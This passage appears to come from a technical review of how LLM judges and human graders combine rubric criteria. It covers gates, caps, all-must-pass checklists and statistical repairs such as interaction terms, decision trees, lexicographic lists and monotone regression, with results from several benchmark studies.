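| Hybrid orbitals | 7 | 0.542 | 1.00 to 2.00 |
| Law of multiple proportions | 6 | 0.985 | 0.98 to 2.00 |

On three questions, the additive fit is almost perfect and the estimates lie close to 1 or 2, so it probably recovered the original marking scheme. The fit is worse on hybrid orbitals (R² = 0.542), apparently because the assistants skipped the checklist when they recognised a right answer. Of the 15 answers they had flagged as correct, 13 got the full 9 points with no criterion ticked. The paper also attributes the poor fit to manual adjustments of one or two points on 51 of the 298 answers. Such a low R² could easily be mistaken for evidence of a gate.

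The first cause is probably enough by itself to explain the poor fit. The regression has no constant term, so it predicts 0 for an answer with no ticks and misses each of the 13 such answers by nine points. Judging by the published spread of scores, those misses alone would lower R² to about 0.5. The adjustments should matter less, since the regression subtracts them before fitting. Interaction terms wouldn't have helped, because they are also 0 when no criteria are ticked. Listing the answers with the largest errors would have revealed the problem.

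Some departures from a points scheme are legitimate. In *SoK*, a review of how people and LLMs grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) notes that German examination law treats such a scheme as an aid that the examiner may depart from. The law also forbids deducting marks again for later steps that are wrong only because of an earlier error. The credit for a later step then depends on the candidate's earlier decisions, so fitting the score as a sum of criteria ticked against the model answer would misdescribe an examiner who followed the law. Nagl found no tests of automatic graders on such follow-on errors.

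### A bar-exam rule with a gap

Under the Thai bar exam's regulation, an answer with the wrong conclusion can score at most 4 out of 10, even if the reasoning is good. An answer with the right conclusion gets 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable, and 9 or 10 if the reasoning is very good.

Under this rule, the effects of reasoning and conclusion on the recorded score aren't additive. At the midpoints of the score ranges, improving the reasoning from somewhat acceptable to good adds 4 points when the conclusion is right (3.5 to 7.5) and 1.5 when it is wrong (1.5 to 3), an interaction of 2.5 points. The interaction nearly disappears on a logarithmic scale, because good reasoning roughly doubles the score in both cases.

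In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 answers, using the same regulation and official answers. The examiners disagreed sharply on three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that the official answer depends on. The regulation doesn't specify whether that omission makes the reasoning unusable.

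| Contested answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

Examiner A treated the missing citation as a gate, while B and C took off a few points. Most LLM judges scored more like B and C, and 22 of the 26 gave these answers an average score of at least 5. The judges seem to have noticed the omission, since the three that the study examined most closely named the missing section in all nine of their explanations.

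GPT-5.4 Mini wrote that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete but still placed the answers in the upper band because the conclusion was right. GPT-5.4 Nano placed two of the three answers in the lowest band because of the missing citation, as examiner A did, but gave the first answer 5.5.

Three answers are a very small sample, and all three have the right conclusion, so they don't show how Mini would score an answer with a wrong one. Mini also gave the highest average score of any judge across the study's 150 answers, so it may simply be lenient. Across all 15 answers, neither judge matched the examiners well. Mini's correlations with them ranged from −0.28 to 0.28 and Nano's correlation with A was 0.22, while the examiners' correlations with each other ranged from 0.43 to 0.75.

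The study warns that choosing a judge for its agreement with a panel favours the majority's reading. If two of three examiners don't treat the omission as a gate, a judge that does will look inaccurate. If the bar council wants the omission to be a gate, that has to be written into the regulation.

### Caps applied in code

*InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) tests chatbots that support people caring for relatives. It scores each conversation as a weighted average of five dimensions: safety (20%), compliance with limits on medical advice (15%), sensitivity to trauma (15%), belonging (34%) and memory (16%). If the chatbot misses an explicit crisis, gives medical advice, gives harmful information or encourages dependency in even one turn, the conversation fails automatically and the code sets all its scores to 0.

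In Madad's worked example, an exhausted daughter asks about her mother's pills. The chatbot is sympathetic for four turns and correctly warns her not to double a dose. In the fifth turn, it recommends spacing the doses 8 to 12 hours apart. This counts as dosing advice, so compliance gets 0, while the other scores range from 75 to 100. The average under the published weights would still be about 75, above the pass mark of 70, but the override sets the overall score to 0.

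The benchmark's headline results don't seem to reflect the override. Madad reports that three of the four tested models broke the medical limits in most scenarios. If each violation had reduced the scenario's score to 0, none of the three could have averaged more than 50%, but they scored 65% to 76% overall. The table lists these figures as weighted averages, so strong memory and warmth offset the violations. Zhang and colleagues warn that this happens whenever a scheme keeps its checks separate and then combines them into one number.

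Code also can't apply a cap to a violation that goes undetected. InvisibleBench first searches for forbidden phrases, a step that Madad estimates catches 60–70% of violations. It leaves subtler cases to an LLM judge that Madad had not yet compared with human experts. The search can also raise false alarms, because the forbidden phrases include advice to ask for a referral to a specialist, which many people would consider sensible. A false alarm on compliance would lower a weighted average by at most about 15 points, but the override reduces the whole score to zero.

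*The Confident Liar* (2026) similarly divides the grading of AI debaters' reasoning between a judge and a formula. The judge scores three qualities from 1 to 3 and separately flags severe failures, such as invented evidence. The formula adds the scores but replaces the total with 0 if there is a flag. Low scores alone can't produce a 0, because the three scores add up to at least 3. *How2Everything* (2026), which grades step-by-step instructions, has the judge list critical failures and fails any answer with at least one listed.

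### Caps left to the judge

Other benchmarks put the cap in the judge's prompt. *UniClawBench* (2026) tells its judge to give no more than 0.40 if most of the required files are missing, and no more than 0.30 if the agent ignored the main restriction on sources. The judge then has to detect the failure, recall the cap and choose a score no higher than it. If one of these steps goes wrong, the final score doesn't show which.

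*SaaSBench* (2026) reports that its judge rarely scores above the maximum given in the prompt, and it clips the scores in code in case that happens. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), by Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, studied 12 people who use LLM evaluators at work. One participant wanted to stop essays under 5,000 characters from scoring more than 5, but the prototype could only rewrite the prompt and score everything again, with no way to enforce the limit. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues then built a system with scoring rules that users can edit directly.

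No published study seems to measure how often judges obey a numerical cap. The nearest evidence is in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026), in which LLMs marked 570 students' programming exams, each worth 35 points. Two human graders had marked each exam, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. The researchers then told the LLM in a short preamble to be harsh, to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and to "never give partial credit" if the task didn't run correctly.

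With the preamble, 14 of 17 open-weights models differed from the human marks by at least 8 points on average. Two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, gave almost every student 0. The closed models changed much less. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17. When the researchers tested the preamble's sentences separately on three open models, the ban on partial credit alone made two of them stop grading, while the word "harsh" made little difference.

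These figures don't show how well the LLMs followed the ban, because the human graders had given partial credit and an LLM that followed it perfectly would also have moved away from their marks. Giving every student 0 doesn't follow the ban either, since it applied only to programs that didn't run correctly and the students averaged about 26 points. On a second exam, the same preamble brought seven of the 17 models closer to the human marks, mainly because it lowered marks that had been too high.

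The ban also contradicted the rest of the prompt, which listed partial credit for each part of a task. Some LLMs seem to have followed both instructions. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the answers marked 0 came with an explanation that itemised partial credit. The contradiction can't be the whole cause, though, because removing the list of partial credits made the marks worse in all five model families tested.

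To measure how often a judge applies a cap, a researcher needs responses that trigger the cap and would otherwise score above it. Suppose 100 responses trigger UniClawBench's 0.40 cap, 90 of them score 0.40 or less, and 60 would have scored that low anyway. The judge then applied the cap in 30 of the 40 cases where it mattered, or 75%. Counting all 100 responses would inflate that rate to 90%. Running the judge again without the sentence about the cap would identify the 40 cases, apart from some random variation. Checking the files in code would then show whether the judge missed the failure or noticed it but didn't apply the cap.

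### Checklists with no room for failure

Under an all-must-pass rule, a response passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, so each item gates all the others. An additive model with a stepped link function can reproduce this rule exactly, as it can the vetoes described earlier.

A plain weighted sum does much worse, though how much worse depends on the sample. If a response meets each of $K$ checks independently with probability $p$, the best linear fit to the verdicts has

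$$R^2 = \frac{K\,p^{K-1}(1-p)}{1-p^K}.$$

For ten checks, R² is 0.01 if responses meet each check half the time and 0.79 if they meet each one 95% of the time.

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested such checklists on security reports, some correct and some with planted errors. Six handwritten checks passed about 96% of the correct reports, but twelve checks written by a language model passed only about 4%. Most of these failures came from checks for things the task had never asked for, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. With a shorter model-written checklist, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%, even though the judge's answers stayed the same.

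The researchers also had the judge read the same checks as a paragraph and give a single verdict. This made almost no difference on the security reports. On RAGTruth, a set of answers that people had checked against source texts, the judge passed 41% of the faithful answers with ten separate checks and 75% with the paragraph. When the judge combined the checks itself, it often passed answers that the strict rule would have failed for a small lapse.

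Asgari and colleagues use the Shapley value to find which checks are responsible for a failure. The Shapley value comes from game theory and divides a joint result among the players according to what each adds, averaged over every order in which they could join. Here the players are the checks, and the result is 1 if the response fails and 0 if it passes. As checks join one by one, the verdict flips when the first failed check arrives. Each failed check is equally likely to arrive first, so if $F$ is the set of failed checks,

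$$\phi_j = \begin{cases} 1/|F| & \text{if the response fails check } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a medical answer fails only the dosage check, that check gets the whole share of the verdict, and correcting the dose would make the answer pass. If the answer also lacks a source, the dosage and source checks each get half, but correcting only one leaves the verdict unchanged. The shares add up to the verdict, but they aren't weights in a weighted sum, where each correction would raise the score on its own.

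The same reasoning applies to a pass. If an answer starts with no criteria met and then meets them one at a time, the verdict changes only when it meets the last one. With ten criteria, each is last in a tenth of the possible orders, so each gets a tenth of the credit. A chart of these values would look like a rubric with ten equal weights, but an answer that meets nine criteria scores 0.9 under that rubric and fails under the actual rule.

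Adding up the shares over many responses shows which checks are useful. A check gets credit for the bad responses it fails and blame for the good ones it fails. It has a unique catch when it is the only check that fails a bad response, so deleting it would let that response through. Two checks that always fail the same responses share the credit, and either could be removed, but not both. A check against a rare danger may get no credit if the sample contains no example of it, even though the rule needs that check.

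When Asgari and colleagues asked language models to improve these checklists without human labels, the models deleted 186 checks over 12 series of revisions. Of these, 78 had each caught an error that no other check caught, and only two had ever failed a correct report. The revised lists still required a report to pass every check, but they let through errors that the originals had caught.

### Ten nearly accurate checks

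Small errors build up quickly under an all-must-pass rule. In Zhu's test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten-item checklists, the model was right on 95.3% of single checks. If its errors were independent, it would judge all ten correctly only

$$0.953^{10} \approx 62\%$$

of the time. The final verdict can still be right when a single check is wrong. An answer that lacks five required claims will fail even if the judge overlooks one of them.

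The direction of the errors therefore matters more than their overall rate. As described earlier, Haiku accepted 10.4% of missing claims but rejected only 0.1% of those present. The table shows how often an answer would pass all ten checks with these error rates, with equal rates in both directions, and with Haiku's rates swapped. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, although Zhu found that they cluster by question.

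| Claims missing from the answer | Equal errors, 4.7% each way | Haiku's errors | Haiku's errors swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (should pass) | 62% | 99% | 33% |
| One (should fail) | 3% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| Two (should fail) | 0.2% | 1% | under 0.1% |

A judge with Haiku's errors almost never fails a complete answer, but it passes one in ten answers that are missing a single claim. This is a serious flaw if the missing claim is a warning about a dangerous drug interaction. The swapped judge fixes this flaw but fails two-thirds of the complete answers.

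A single grading error is less likely to change the result when the pass mark is in the middle of the scale, because most answers don't score close to it. When Zhu required at least five of the ten claims, Haiku's pass-or-fail decisions matched the answer key for 93% of answers. That rule is compensatory, though, because an answer can pass with any five claims.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes judges that got single checks wrong, some by ignoring explicit requirements and others by inventing new ones. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer for not calling the required filter a necessary safeguard, even though the answer described the filter. Under an all-must-pass rule, one such invented requirement is enough to fail a good response.

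Allowing one failed check reduces the number of correct answers rejected by mistake. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct answers, independently of the others, only 60% of those answers pass all ten, but 91% pass at least nine. However, the looser rule also passes an answer whose only failure is a dangerous dose. A rubric could instead require answers to pass the dosage check and allow one failure among the other nine, which would pass 88% of correct answers.

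## Interaction terms, trees and lexicographic rules as repairs

If a researcher suspects a gate, they can replace the weighted sum with a formula that allows for one. The options range from a weighted sum with one extra parameter to a separate prediction for every combination of criterion scores. The more flexible formulas can describe more kinds of grader, but most need more data and are harder to interpret.

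### Curves for single criteria

The smallest repair gives each criterion a curve instead of a straight line. Analysts usually build the curves from splines, which are short polynomial pieces that join smoothly, and add a penalty to keep the curves from fitting noise. These curves are enough to describe the essay grader who adds two points for a third source. The model stays easy to read because one chart per criterion shows all of it. But without a link function, style still adds the same number of points to right and wrong answers, so curves alone can't represent a gate.

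Curves add nothing when a criterion has only two levels, because a straight line passes through any two points. They don't help with JudgeProfile's readings of +1, 0 and −1 either. If a judge doesn't favour either position, losing on clarity must hurt a response as much as winning on clarity helps it, so the effects of the three values lie on a straight line.

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, compared an additive model with a neural network, which can also represent interactions. Ten LLM judges, each with its own rubric, scored 2,000 answers. A language model also rated how much it liked each answer while playing one of 14 characters, such as a child or a chief executive, picked at random for each answer. Both models used the judges' ten scores to predict this rating, and the additive model had an R² of 0.575 and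 the network 0.578. When the researchers instead used the average of all 14 characters' ratings, the additive model had an R² of 0.695 and the network 0.690. The experiment therefore detected no benefit from modeling interactions between the judges' scores.

The experiment shows less about curves, because the linear baseline, which reached 0.544, fits a single line to the average of the ten scores. The additive model could have beaten it just by weighting the judges unequally. Harmlessness was among the least important of the ten judges by a measure of statistical significance, but that would happen in any sample with few harmful answers, even if every character applied a veto.

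### One gate multiplied by the other criteria

If the analyst has a particular gate in mind, such as correctness, the natural repair is to multiply it by everything else. Let $g$ be 1 for a response that passes the gate and 0 for one that fails, and let $x_k$ be the scores on the other criteria:

$$S = b + a\,g + \sum_k w_k x_k + g\sum_k v_k x_k.$$

Ordinary least squares can fit this formula, and the formula's weights are easy to interpret. Criterion $k$ adds $w_k$ to the score of a failed response and $w_k + v_k$ to the score of a passing one, so under a hard gate every $w_k$ is 0. In this form, the capped grader's score is $2 + 4 \times \text{correct} + 4 \times \text{correct} \times \text{polished}$.

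With 87 criteria, letting one gate interact with each of the others adds 86 product terms. The fit is the same as that of two regressions, one on the failed responses and one on the rest, so the number of failures limits how much the analyst can learn. If 1% of 50,000 responses fail, the analyst has to estimate 87 coefficients from 500 responses.

The analyst can get by with fewer failures by assuming that failing the gate shrinks the credit for every other criterion by the same proportion:

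$$S = b + a\,g + \big(g + \lambda(1-g)\big)\sum_k w_k x_k.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of the usual credit that a failed response keeps, from 1 for a weighted sum to 0 for a hard gate. The analyst can try values between 0 and 1, fit the weights for each, and keep the value that best predicts held-out scores. This formula is wrong for a grader that ignores the style of a wrong answer but still gives credit for admitting uncertainty.

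Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, use the same factor in a training reward, with $g$ as the estimated probability that a response meets a prerequisite. They set $\lambda$ by hand, at 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 for criteria that apply only in certain contexts. Use of evidence, for example, depends strongly on factual grounding. If a response scores 0.9 for evidence and 0.7 for grounding, its evidence score becomes $0.9 \times (0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.2) \approx 0.68$.

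They trained two language models with this reward, a flat weighted sum and a hard gate, and averaged the results over three benchmarks:

| Trained model | Weighted sum | Hard gate | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than no gate. Lv and colleagues argue that hard gates are brittle when criterion scores are noisy, because one misjudged prerequisite wipes out credit the response earned. Their results show which reward trains a better model, not which formula describes an existing grader, but noise causes a similar problem when fitting a gate. If many correctness scores are close to the pass mark, rounding them to pass or fail puts some responses in the wrong group, and using a probability for $g$ avoids the rounding.

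### Every pair of criteria

An analyst who doesn't know which criterion is the gate could include the product of every pair. For 87 criteria, that means $87 \times 86 / 2 = 3{,}741$ extra terms. There will be very little data for many of them. If two kinds of failure each occur independently in 1% of responses, only about five responses in 50,000 will have both.

Testing thousands of terms also produces many false alarms. If the criteria didn't interact, a 5% significance test would still flag about 187 of the 3,741 products, compared with about four of the 86 for a single gate. The usual remedy is the lasso, a penalty on the total size of the weights that sets most of them to exactly zero. But when several criteria measure nearly the same thing, which one the lasso keeps can be arbitrary. It might keep the product of style and factual accuracy in one sample and the product of style and final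 answer in the next.

### A cap on the weighted sum

Pairwise interaction terms can't describe a cap that affects only some failed responses. Suppose a grader gives wrong answers at most 3 points, and four wrong answers have weighted sums of 1, 2, 5 and 8. Their scores are 1, 2, 3 and 3. The score rises with the weighted sum only until it reaches the cap, but the gate formula would fit a single straight line to all four.

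With $T$ for the weighted sum and $c$ for the cap, the rule is

$$S = \begin{cases} T & \text{if the response passes,}\\ \min(T, c) & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

A cap adds one number to the weighted sum, or two if the analyst also has to estimate the pass mark. It can be written like a line from a rubric, such as "no more than 3 if the final answer is wrong". Fitting the capped model takes more work than ordinary regression because the weights determine which responses hit the cap. The analyst can try each plausible cap and pass mark, search for the best weights from several starting points, and compare the results on held-out responses.

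Locating the cap requires failed responses with sums both above and below it. If all their sums are above the cap, it looks like a hard gate. If all are below, the cap never applies and the grader looks fully compensatory.

The table compares the size of these repairs when all 87 criteria are yes-or-no.

| Repair | What it adds to the weighted sum |
|---|---|
| A curve for each criterion | Nothing |
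| One gate with a shared $\lambda$ | 1 number |
| A cap with a known pass mark | 1 number |
| One gate multiplied by each other criterion | 86 terms |
| All pairs | 3,741 terms |
| A separate score for every combination | About $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ combinations |

### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts responses by one criterion at a time. The standard algorithm tries every criterion and cut-off, makes the split that reduces squared error the most, and repeats this within each group. Cross-validation, which tests the tree on data left out of the fit, then determines how many splits to keep. For the capped grader, with half the answers wrong, the tree first splits on correctness. The gate is visible in the tree because every wrong answer gets a 2, and only the right answers are split by polish, with plain ones getting a 6 and polished ones a 10.

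When only 1% of answers are wrong, the same algorithm splits on polish first, because that removes 3.92 of the 4.32 points of variance, while splitting on correctness removes only 0.36. In a sample of 1,000, each half then contains five wrong answers. Analysts often require at least 20 responses in every final group, and that rule would stop the tree from separating the wrong answers, so the tree would not show the gate at all.

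Trees are also a clumsy way to represent addition. If a grader counts how many of ten yes-or-no criteria a response meets, a weighted sum needs ten equal weights, but an exact tree needs 1,024 final groups. A compromise is to split once on the suspected gate and fit a weighted sum on each side, which is equivalent to the earlier formula with 86 product terms.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a larger version of this compromise in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. Their algorithm chose the splits from the data and fitted a separate model in each final group. They used this tree to predict which short stories readers would upvote and which papers a conference would accept, and it did worse than a single model for all the texts in both cases. The tree's AUC (the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other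 one, where guessing gives 0.5) was 0.612 for stories and 0.619 for papers, compared with 0.670 and 0.646 for the single model. Each final group had only 4% to 20% of the data, and a small change in a criterion score could send a text to a different model.

Boosting, which adds up many small trees, avoids much of this instability. If each tree has at most two splits, the total can include curves and pairwise interactions but nothing more complex. Deeper trees allow interactions between more criteria. However, nobody can read hundreds of trees as a scoring rule.

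### Lexicographic lists

To fit a lexicographic rule, the analyst has to find the order of the criteria. If the judge's choices contain no errors, the analyst can look for a criterion on which the winner never scored below the loser, put it first, and set aside every pair it decides. The analyst then repeats this with the remaining pairs to find the next criterion. If pairs remain and no criterion qualifies, no strict order fits the data.

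Under a strict lexicographic rule, a few choices are enough to make strong predictions. Suppose a judge compares answers on correctness, style and tone, and picks A over B even though A is better on correctness and worse on the other two. Correctness must then come first in the rule, so the judge should also prefer A to every other answer that is less correct. This prediction doesn't follow if the judge uses a weighted sum with unknown weights.

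Allowing criteria to tie in importance makes it much harder to work out whether a set of choices implies a further preference. *Computation and Complexity of Preference Inference Based on Hierarchical Models* (Wilson, George and O'Sullivan, 2015) shows that this problem can be solved in polynomial time when the criteria have a strict order. If even two criteria may share a place in the order, with their scores combined, the problem becomes coNP-complete, so no method can be fast in every case unless P equals NP. The problem becomes easy again if the analyst decides in advance which criteria belong together.

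Real judges also contradict themselves, so the analyst usually has to look for the list with the fewest errors. A computer can't try every ordering of 87 criteria, but it can check all 635,970 ways to choose the first three in order. JudgeProfile's data would be enough for this, because a list uses only the winner on each criterion. The analyst could then compare the best three-criterion list with the logistic regression on held-out pairs.

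### Monotone regression

Kitch and Shah's algorithm, the most flexible of these repairs, is based on isotonic regression, which keeps predictions from falling as a criterion score rises. Suppose papers that differ only in soundness get average ratings of 3, 5 and 4 as soundness goes from 1 to 3. Because the average falls at the last step, the regression pools the last two groups and, if they are equally large, predicts 3, 4.5 and 4.5. If one paper is sounder and another is better presented, the regression doesn't restrict which gets the higher prediction.

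A penalty pulls these predictions towards a weighted sum, and held-out data determine its strength. Kitch and Shah prove that if the true rule is linear, the algorithm's worst-case error is at most a constant factor larger than linear regression's. They also prove that, for any monotone rule, the error approaches zero as the number of responses grows, provided every combination of scores can occur. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ responses and $d$ criteria. Halving the bound takes 8 times as much data with three criteria and 64 times as much with six. Halving it with 87 criteria is impractical, so the analyst would first have to choose a few criteria or merge them into groups.

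When there are few combinations, the monotone algorithm needs few responses to outperform linear regression. In the earlier lowest-criterion simulation, which had two criteria on a five-point scale, linear regression's error was 1.2 times the monotone algorithm's with 50 responses and over 13 times with 1,000.

The analyst also has to know the direction of each effect. The safety grader from earlier gives a vague answer a 6 and a detailed one an 8 when the request is benign, but a 4 and a 2 when it is harmful. An isotonic regression that assumes detail never lowers the score would pool the two answers to the harmful request and give each a 3. Detail would then appear to have no effect on the score when the request is harmful, so the reversal would look like a hard gate.

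Missing combinations can mislead the analyst in a similar way. Unless held-out data favour a pure weighted sum, the algorithm fills each gap with the midpoint of the range that the neighbouring predictions allow. In the sample with no plain wrong answers, it would predict a score of 2 for such answers. The capped grader does give them a 2, but the algorithm would have made the same prediction even if the grader gave them a 1.

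### Hotel ratings

The Tripadvisor guests rated hotels from one to five stars on six criteria, which gives 15,625 possible combinations of scores. Kitch and Shah had between 197,000 and 371,000 reviews in each group. The table shows mean squared errors on held-out reviews. Avoidable error is again how far a rule's error exceeds that of the best possible monotone rule.

| Guests | Total error, linear | Total error, monotone | Avoidable error, linear | Avoidable error, monotone |
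|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2019 | 0.245 | 0.217 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Business | 0.209 | 0.192 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| Couples | 0.176 | 0.161 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| Families | 0.219 | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.011 |

The monotone algorithm cut avoidable error by 54% to 69%, but total error by only 8% to 12%, because the same reduction is a smaller share of a larger number. For all guests, error fell by 0.028, which is most of the avoidable error (0.041) but a small part of the total (0.245). Kitch and Shah suggest that linear regression may be good enough for predicting scores from noisy data, and that the flexible method is more useful for learning how people combine the criteria.

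This doesn't show how much of the gain came from interactions. The fitted curves flatten out: with the other criteria at three stars, raising service from one star to two made a large difference, but raising it from four to five made almost none. An additive model with curves could describe that, but the comparison includes only a linear one. Curves might account for most of the improvement, and fitting a curved additive model to the same reviews would test this.

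The 75,859 human reviews from ICLR 2026 are also strong evidence against a linear fit. Of all the settings tried, error on held-out data was lowest with no pull towards a weighted sum and highest with a pure weighted sum.

### Bounties and upvotes

Spangher and colleagues separated the effects of curves from those of interactions. They predicted which stories had received many upvotes and which answers had won a bounty (a reward offered by a user) on two question-and-answer sites, one for mathematics and one for programming. They had language models score the texts on 59 to 85 criteria per task, then fitted increasingly flexible models to the same scores. The table shows each model's AUC.

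| Model | Mathematics bounties | Programming bounties | Story upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.717 | 0.772 | 0.658 |
| Spline curves, no interactions | 0.718 | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| Boosted trees, two questions each | 0.720 | 0.776 | 0.655 |
| Boosted trees, four questions each | 0.720 | 0.776 | 0.643 |
| Boosted trees, six questions each | 0.720 | 0.776 | 0.639 |
| Average of the 50 most similar texts | 0.699 | 0.754 | 0.636 |

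Pairwise interactions added only 0.001 to 0.002. More complex interactions added nothing on the bounty tasks and worsened predictions for stories, probably because there were only 6,600 stories, compared with about 24,000 answers for each bounty task. In a separate comparison on the bounty tasks, a model with explicit products of the 20 strongest criteria scored 0.707 and 0.761, lower than the linear model's scores.

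The target here was human preference, not a judge's score, so the results don't show how any LLM judge combines its criteria. Bounties and upvotes depend on what different people value, who saw the text and when. As with the pooled peer reviews, mixing people who apply a gate with people who don't would weaken any interaction in the combined data.

Modeling a gate that few answers fail can also add very little to the AUC. Suppose 1% of the answers without a bounty fail a strict gate, and a linear model ranks them below bounty winners 72% of the time, about as often as other answers without a bounty. A model that captured the gate perfectly would rank them below the winners every time, which would add $0.01 \times 0.28 \approx 0.003$ to the AUC. The measured gains are about that small, so they are consistent with either no gate or a strict gate that few answers fail.

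For stories, missing criteria mattered much more than how the model combined the ones it had. A language model trained on the text itself reached an AUC of 0.792, while the model that used only criterion scores reached 0.665 in the same comparison, and no formula for combining the criteria came close to closing that gap.

### Why the two studies can both be right

The results of the hotel and bounty studies don't necessarily conflict. The monotone algorithm's large gain is in avoidable error, which Spangher and colleagues didn't report. Its gain over a linear model may also come mostly from fitting curves. It also had far more data for estimating six criteria than Spangher and colleagues had for estimating 59 to 85.

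The scores also come from different sources. Each hotel guest gave both the criterion scores and the overall score, so the fitted rule describes how guests turn criterion scores into an overall score. In the bounty study, a language model gave the criterion scores and other people decided the outcome. Any difference between the model's clarity scores and those people's judgments of clarity adds noise to the criteria, which weakens the estimated interactions.

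An LLM judge that scores both the criteria and the whole response is more like the hotel guests. It may also be less noisy than a group of people. In Kitch and Shah's analysis of peer reviews, the smallest squared error that any monotone rule could achieve was 0.32 for GPT-4o and 1.25 for human reviewers. With less noise, a better formula should make a more visible difference to a judge's predicted scores. But if the judge uses 87 criteria and the sample is small, the analyst, like Spangher and colleagues, has too few responses to estimate the many possible interactions.

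### Other comparisons of aggregators

Two other studies compared ways of combining LLM-scored criteria, and their results were more favourable to flexible models. In *HD-Eval*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score texts on a hierarchy of criteria and trained four models to predict human ratings. In *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) used a much smaller judge, Qwen3-1.7B, to predict helpful votes on product reviews and the amount of key information that summaries preserved. The table shows correlations with the human signal. For *HD-Eval*, the correlations are for models trained on a quarter of the ratings.

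| Task | Linear | Single tree | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HD-Eval*, summaries | 0.568 | 0.488 | 0.607 | 0.598 |
| *HD-Eval*, conversations | 0.495 | 0.401 | 0.589 | 0.591 |
| *HD-Eval*, text written from data | 0.448 | 0.397 | 0.413 | 0.494 |
| Bang and colleagues, product reviews | 0.376 | – | 0.379 | 0.408 |
| Bang and colleagues, summaries | 0.160 | – | 0.116 | 0.178 |

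The neural network beat linear regression on all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.10. The random forest, which averages many trees, beat linear regression on three. The single tree, the easiest of the non-linear models to read, came last wherever it was tested. Neither study included an additive model with curves, so the networks' advantage could come from curves, interactions or both. On a sixth task, detecting signs of depression in tweets, all three of Bang and colleagues' models were between 78.4% and 78.7% accurate.

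By contrast, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found that changing the aggregation made almost no difference. They kept each judge's criterion scores fixed and combined them in four ways, using two weighting schemes on either a flat list of criteria or a tree of grouped criteria. The best change raised agreement with human preferences from 73.00% to 73.27%, and most of the others lowered it.

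This is weak evidence about gates, because none of the four schemes is described as having one. Grouping criteria in a tree doesn't create a gate by itself. If a correctness group has a weight of 0.6 and contains two equally weighted criteria, each has a weight of 0.3 in the total. Qian and colleagues show that different weights made little difference on their data, but they didn't test what happens when one failure stops the other criteria from counting.

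A related experiment of theirs shows a risk of strict step-by-step rules. The judge first picked the branches of the tree that might contain a violation, then checked only the criteria in those branches. For responses with violations in several branches, DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified exactly the right set 16.4% of the time, compared with 23.9% when it checked every criterion separately. If the judge wrongly cleared a branch at the first step, it did not check for the violations inside. A lexicographic list or a tree that relies on a noisy first criterion can fail in the same way.

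### Testing the repaired summary

A repair should improve the predictions the gate affects, but an overall R² may not show whether it does. In the sample with 1% wrong answers, the weighted sum's typical error is 0.2 points across all answers but 1.98 points on the wrong ones. The analyst should therefore report the error separately for responses that fail the gate. This requires holding out enough failures, which usually means oversampling them.

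Ranking also needs a separate check, both among failed responses and between failed and passing ones. The weighted sum correctly predicts a lower score for a polished wrong answer (3.98) than for a plain right one (6.02). But it also predicts that polished wrong answers will score almost four points higher than plain wrong ones, when the grader gives both the same score. For a safety gate, the most useful number may be how many failed responses each formula would put above the pass mark, compared with how many the judge actually passes.

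Edited answers provide a stricter test, because the analyst can change one thing and see whether the formula predicts what happens. Suppose the analyst fits a weighted sum and a gate to ordinary answers in which 1% are wrong, then edits some new ones. For the capped grader, the two formulas predict very different changes:

| Edit | Weighted sum predicts | Gate predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Polish a wrong answer | +3.96 | 0 |
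| Polish a right answer | +3.96 | +4 |
| Correct a plain answer | +6 | +4 |
| Correct a polished answer | +6 | +8 |

Polishing right answers would hardly distinguish the formulas, even with thousands of edits, but the other three kinds of edit would do so quickly. The analyst should write down the predictions before scoring the edited answers, and shouldn't use those answers to adjust the formulas.

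The third test is whether the rule stays the same when the data change. The analyst can refit it on many random resamples, drawing whole questions instead of single answers, and count how often the same criterion is the gate with a similar pass mark. If correctness is the gate in 95 of 100 resamples, the analyst can say with some confidence that the judge gates on correctness. If the gate varies among correctness, factual accuracy and logical validity, the data may support a gate on errors in general but not on any one of those criteria.

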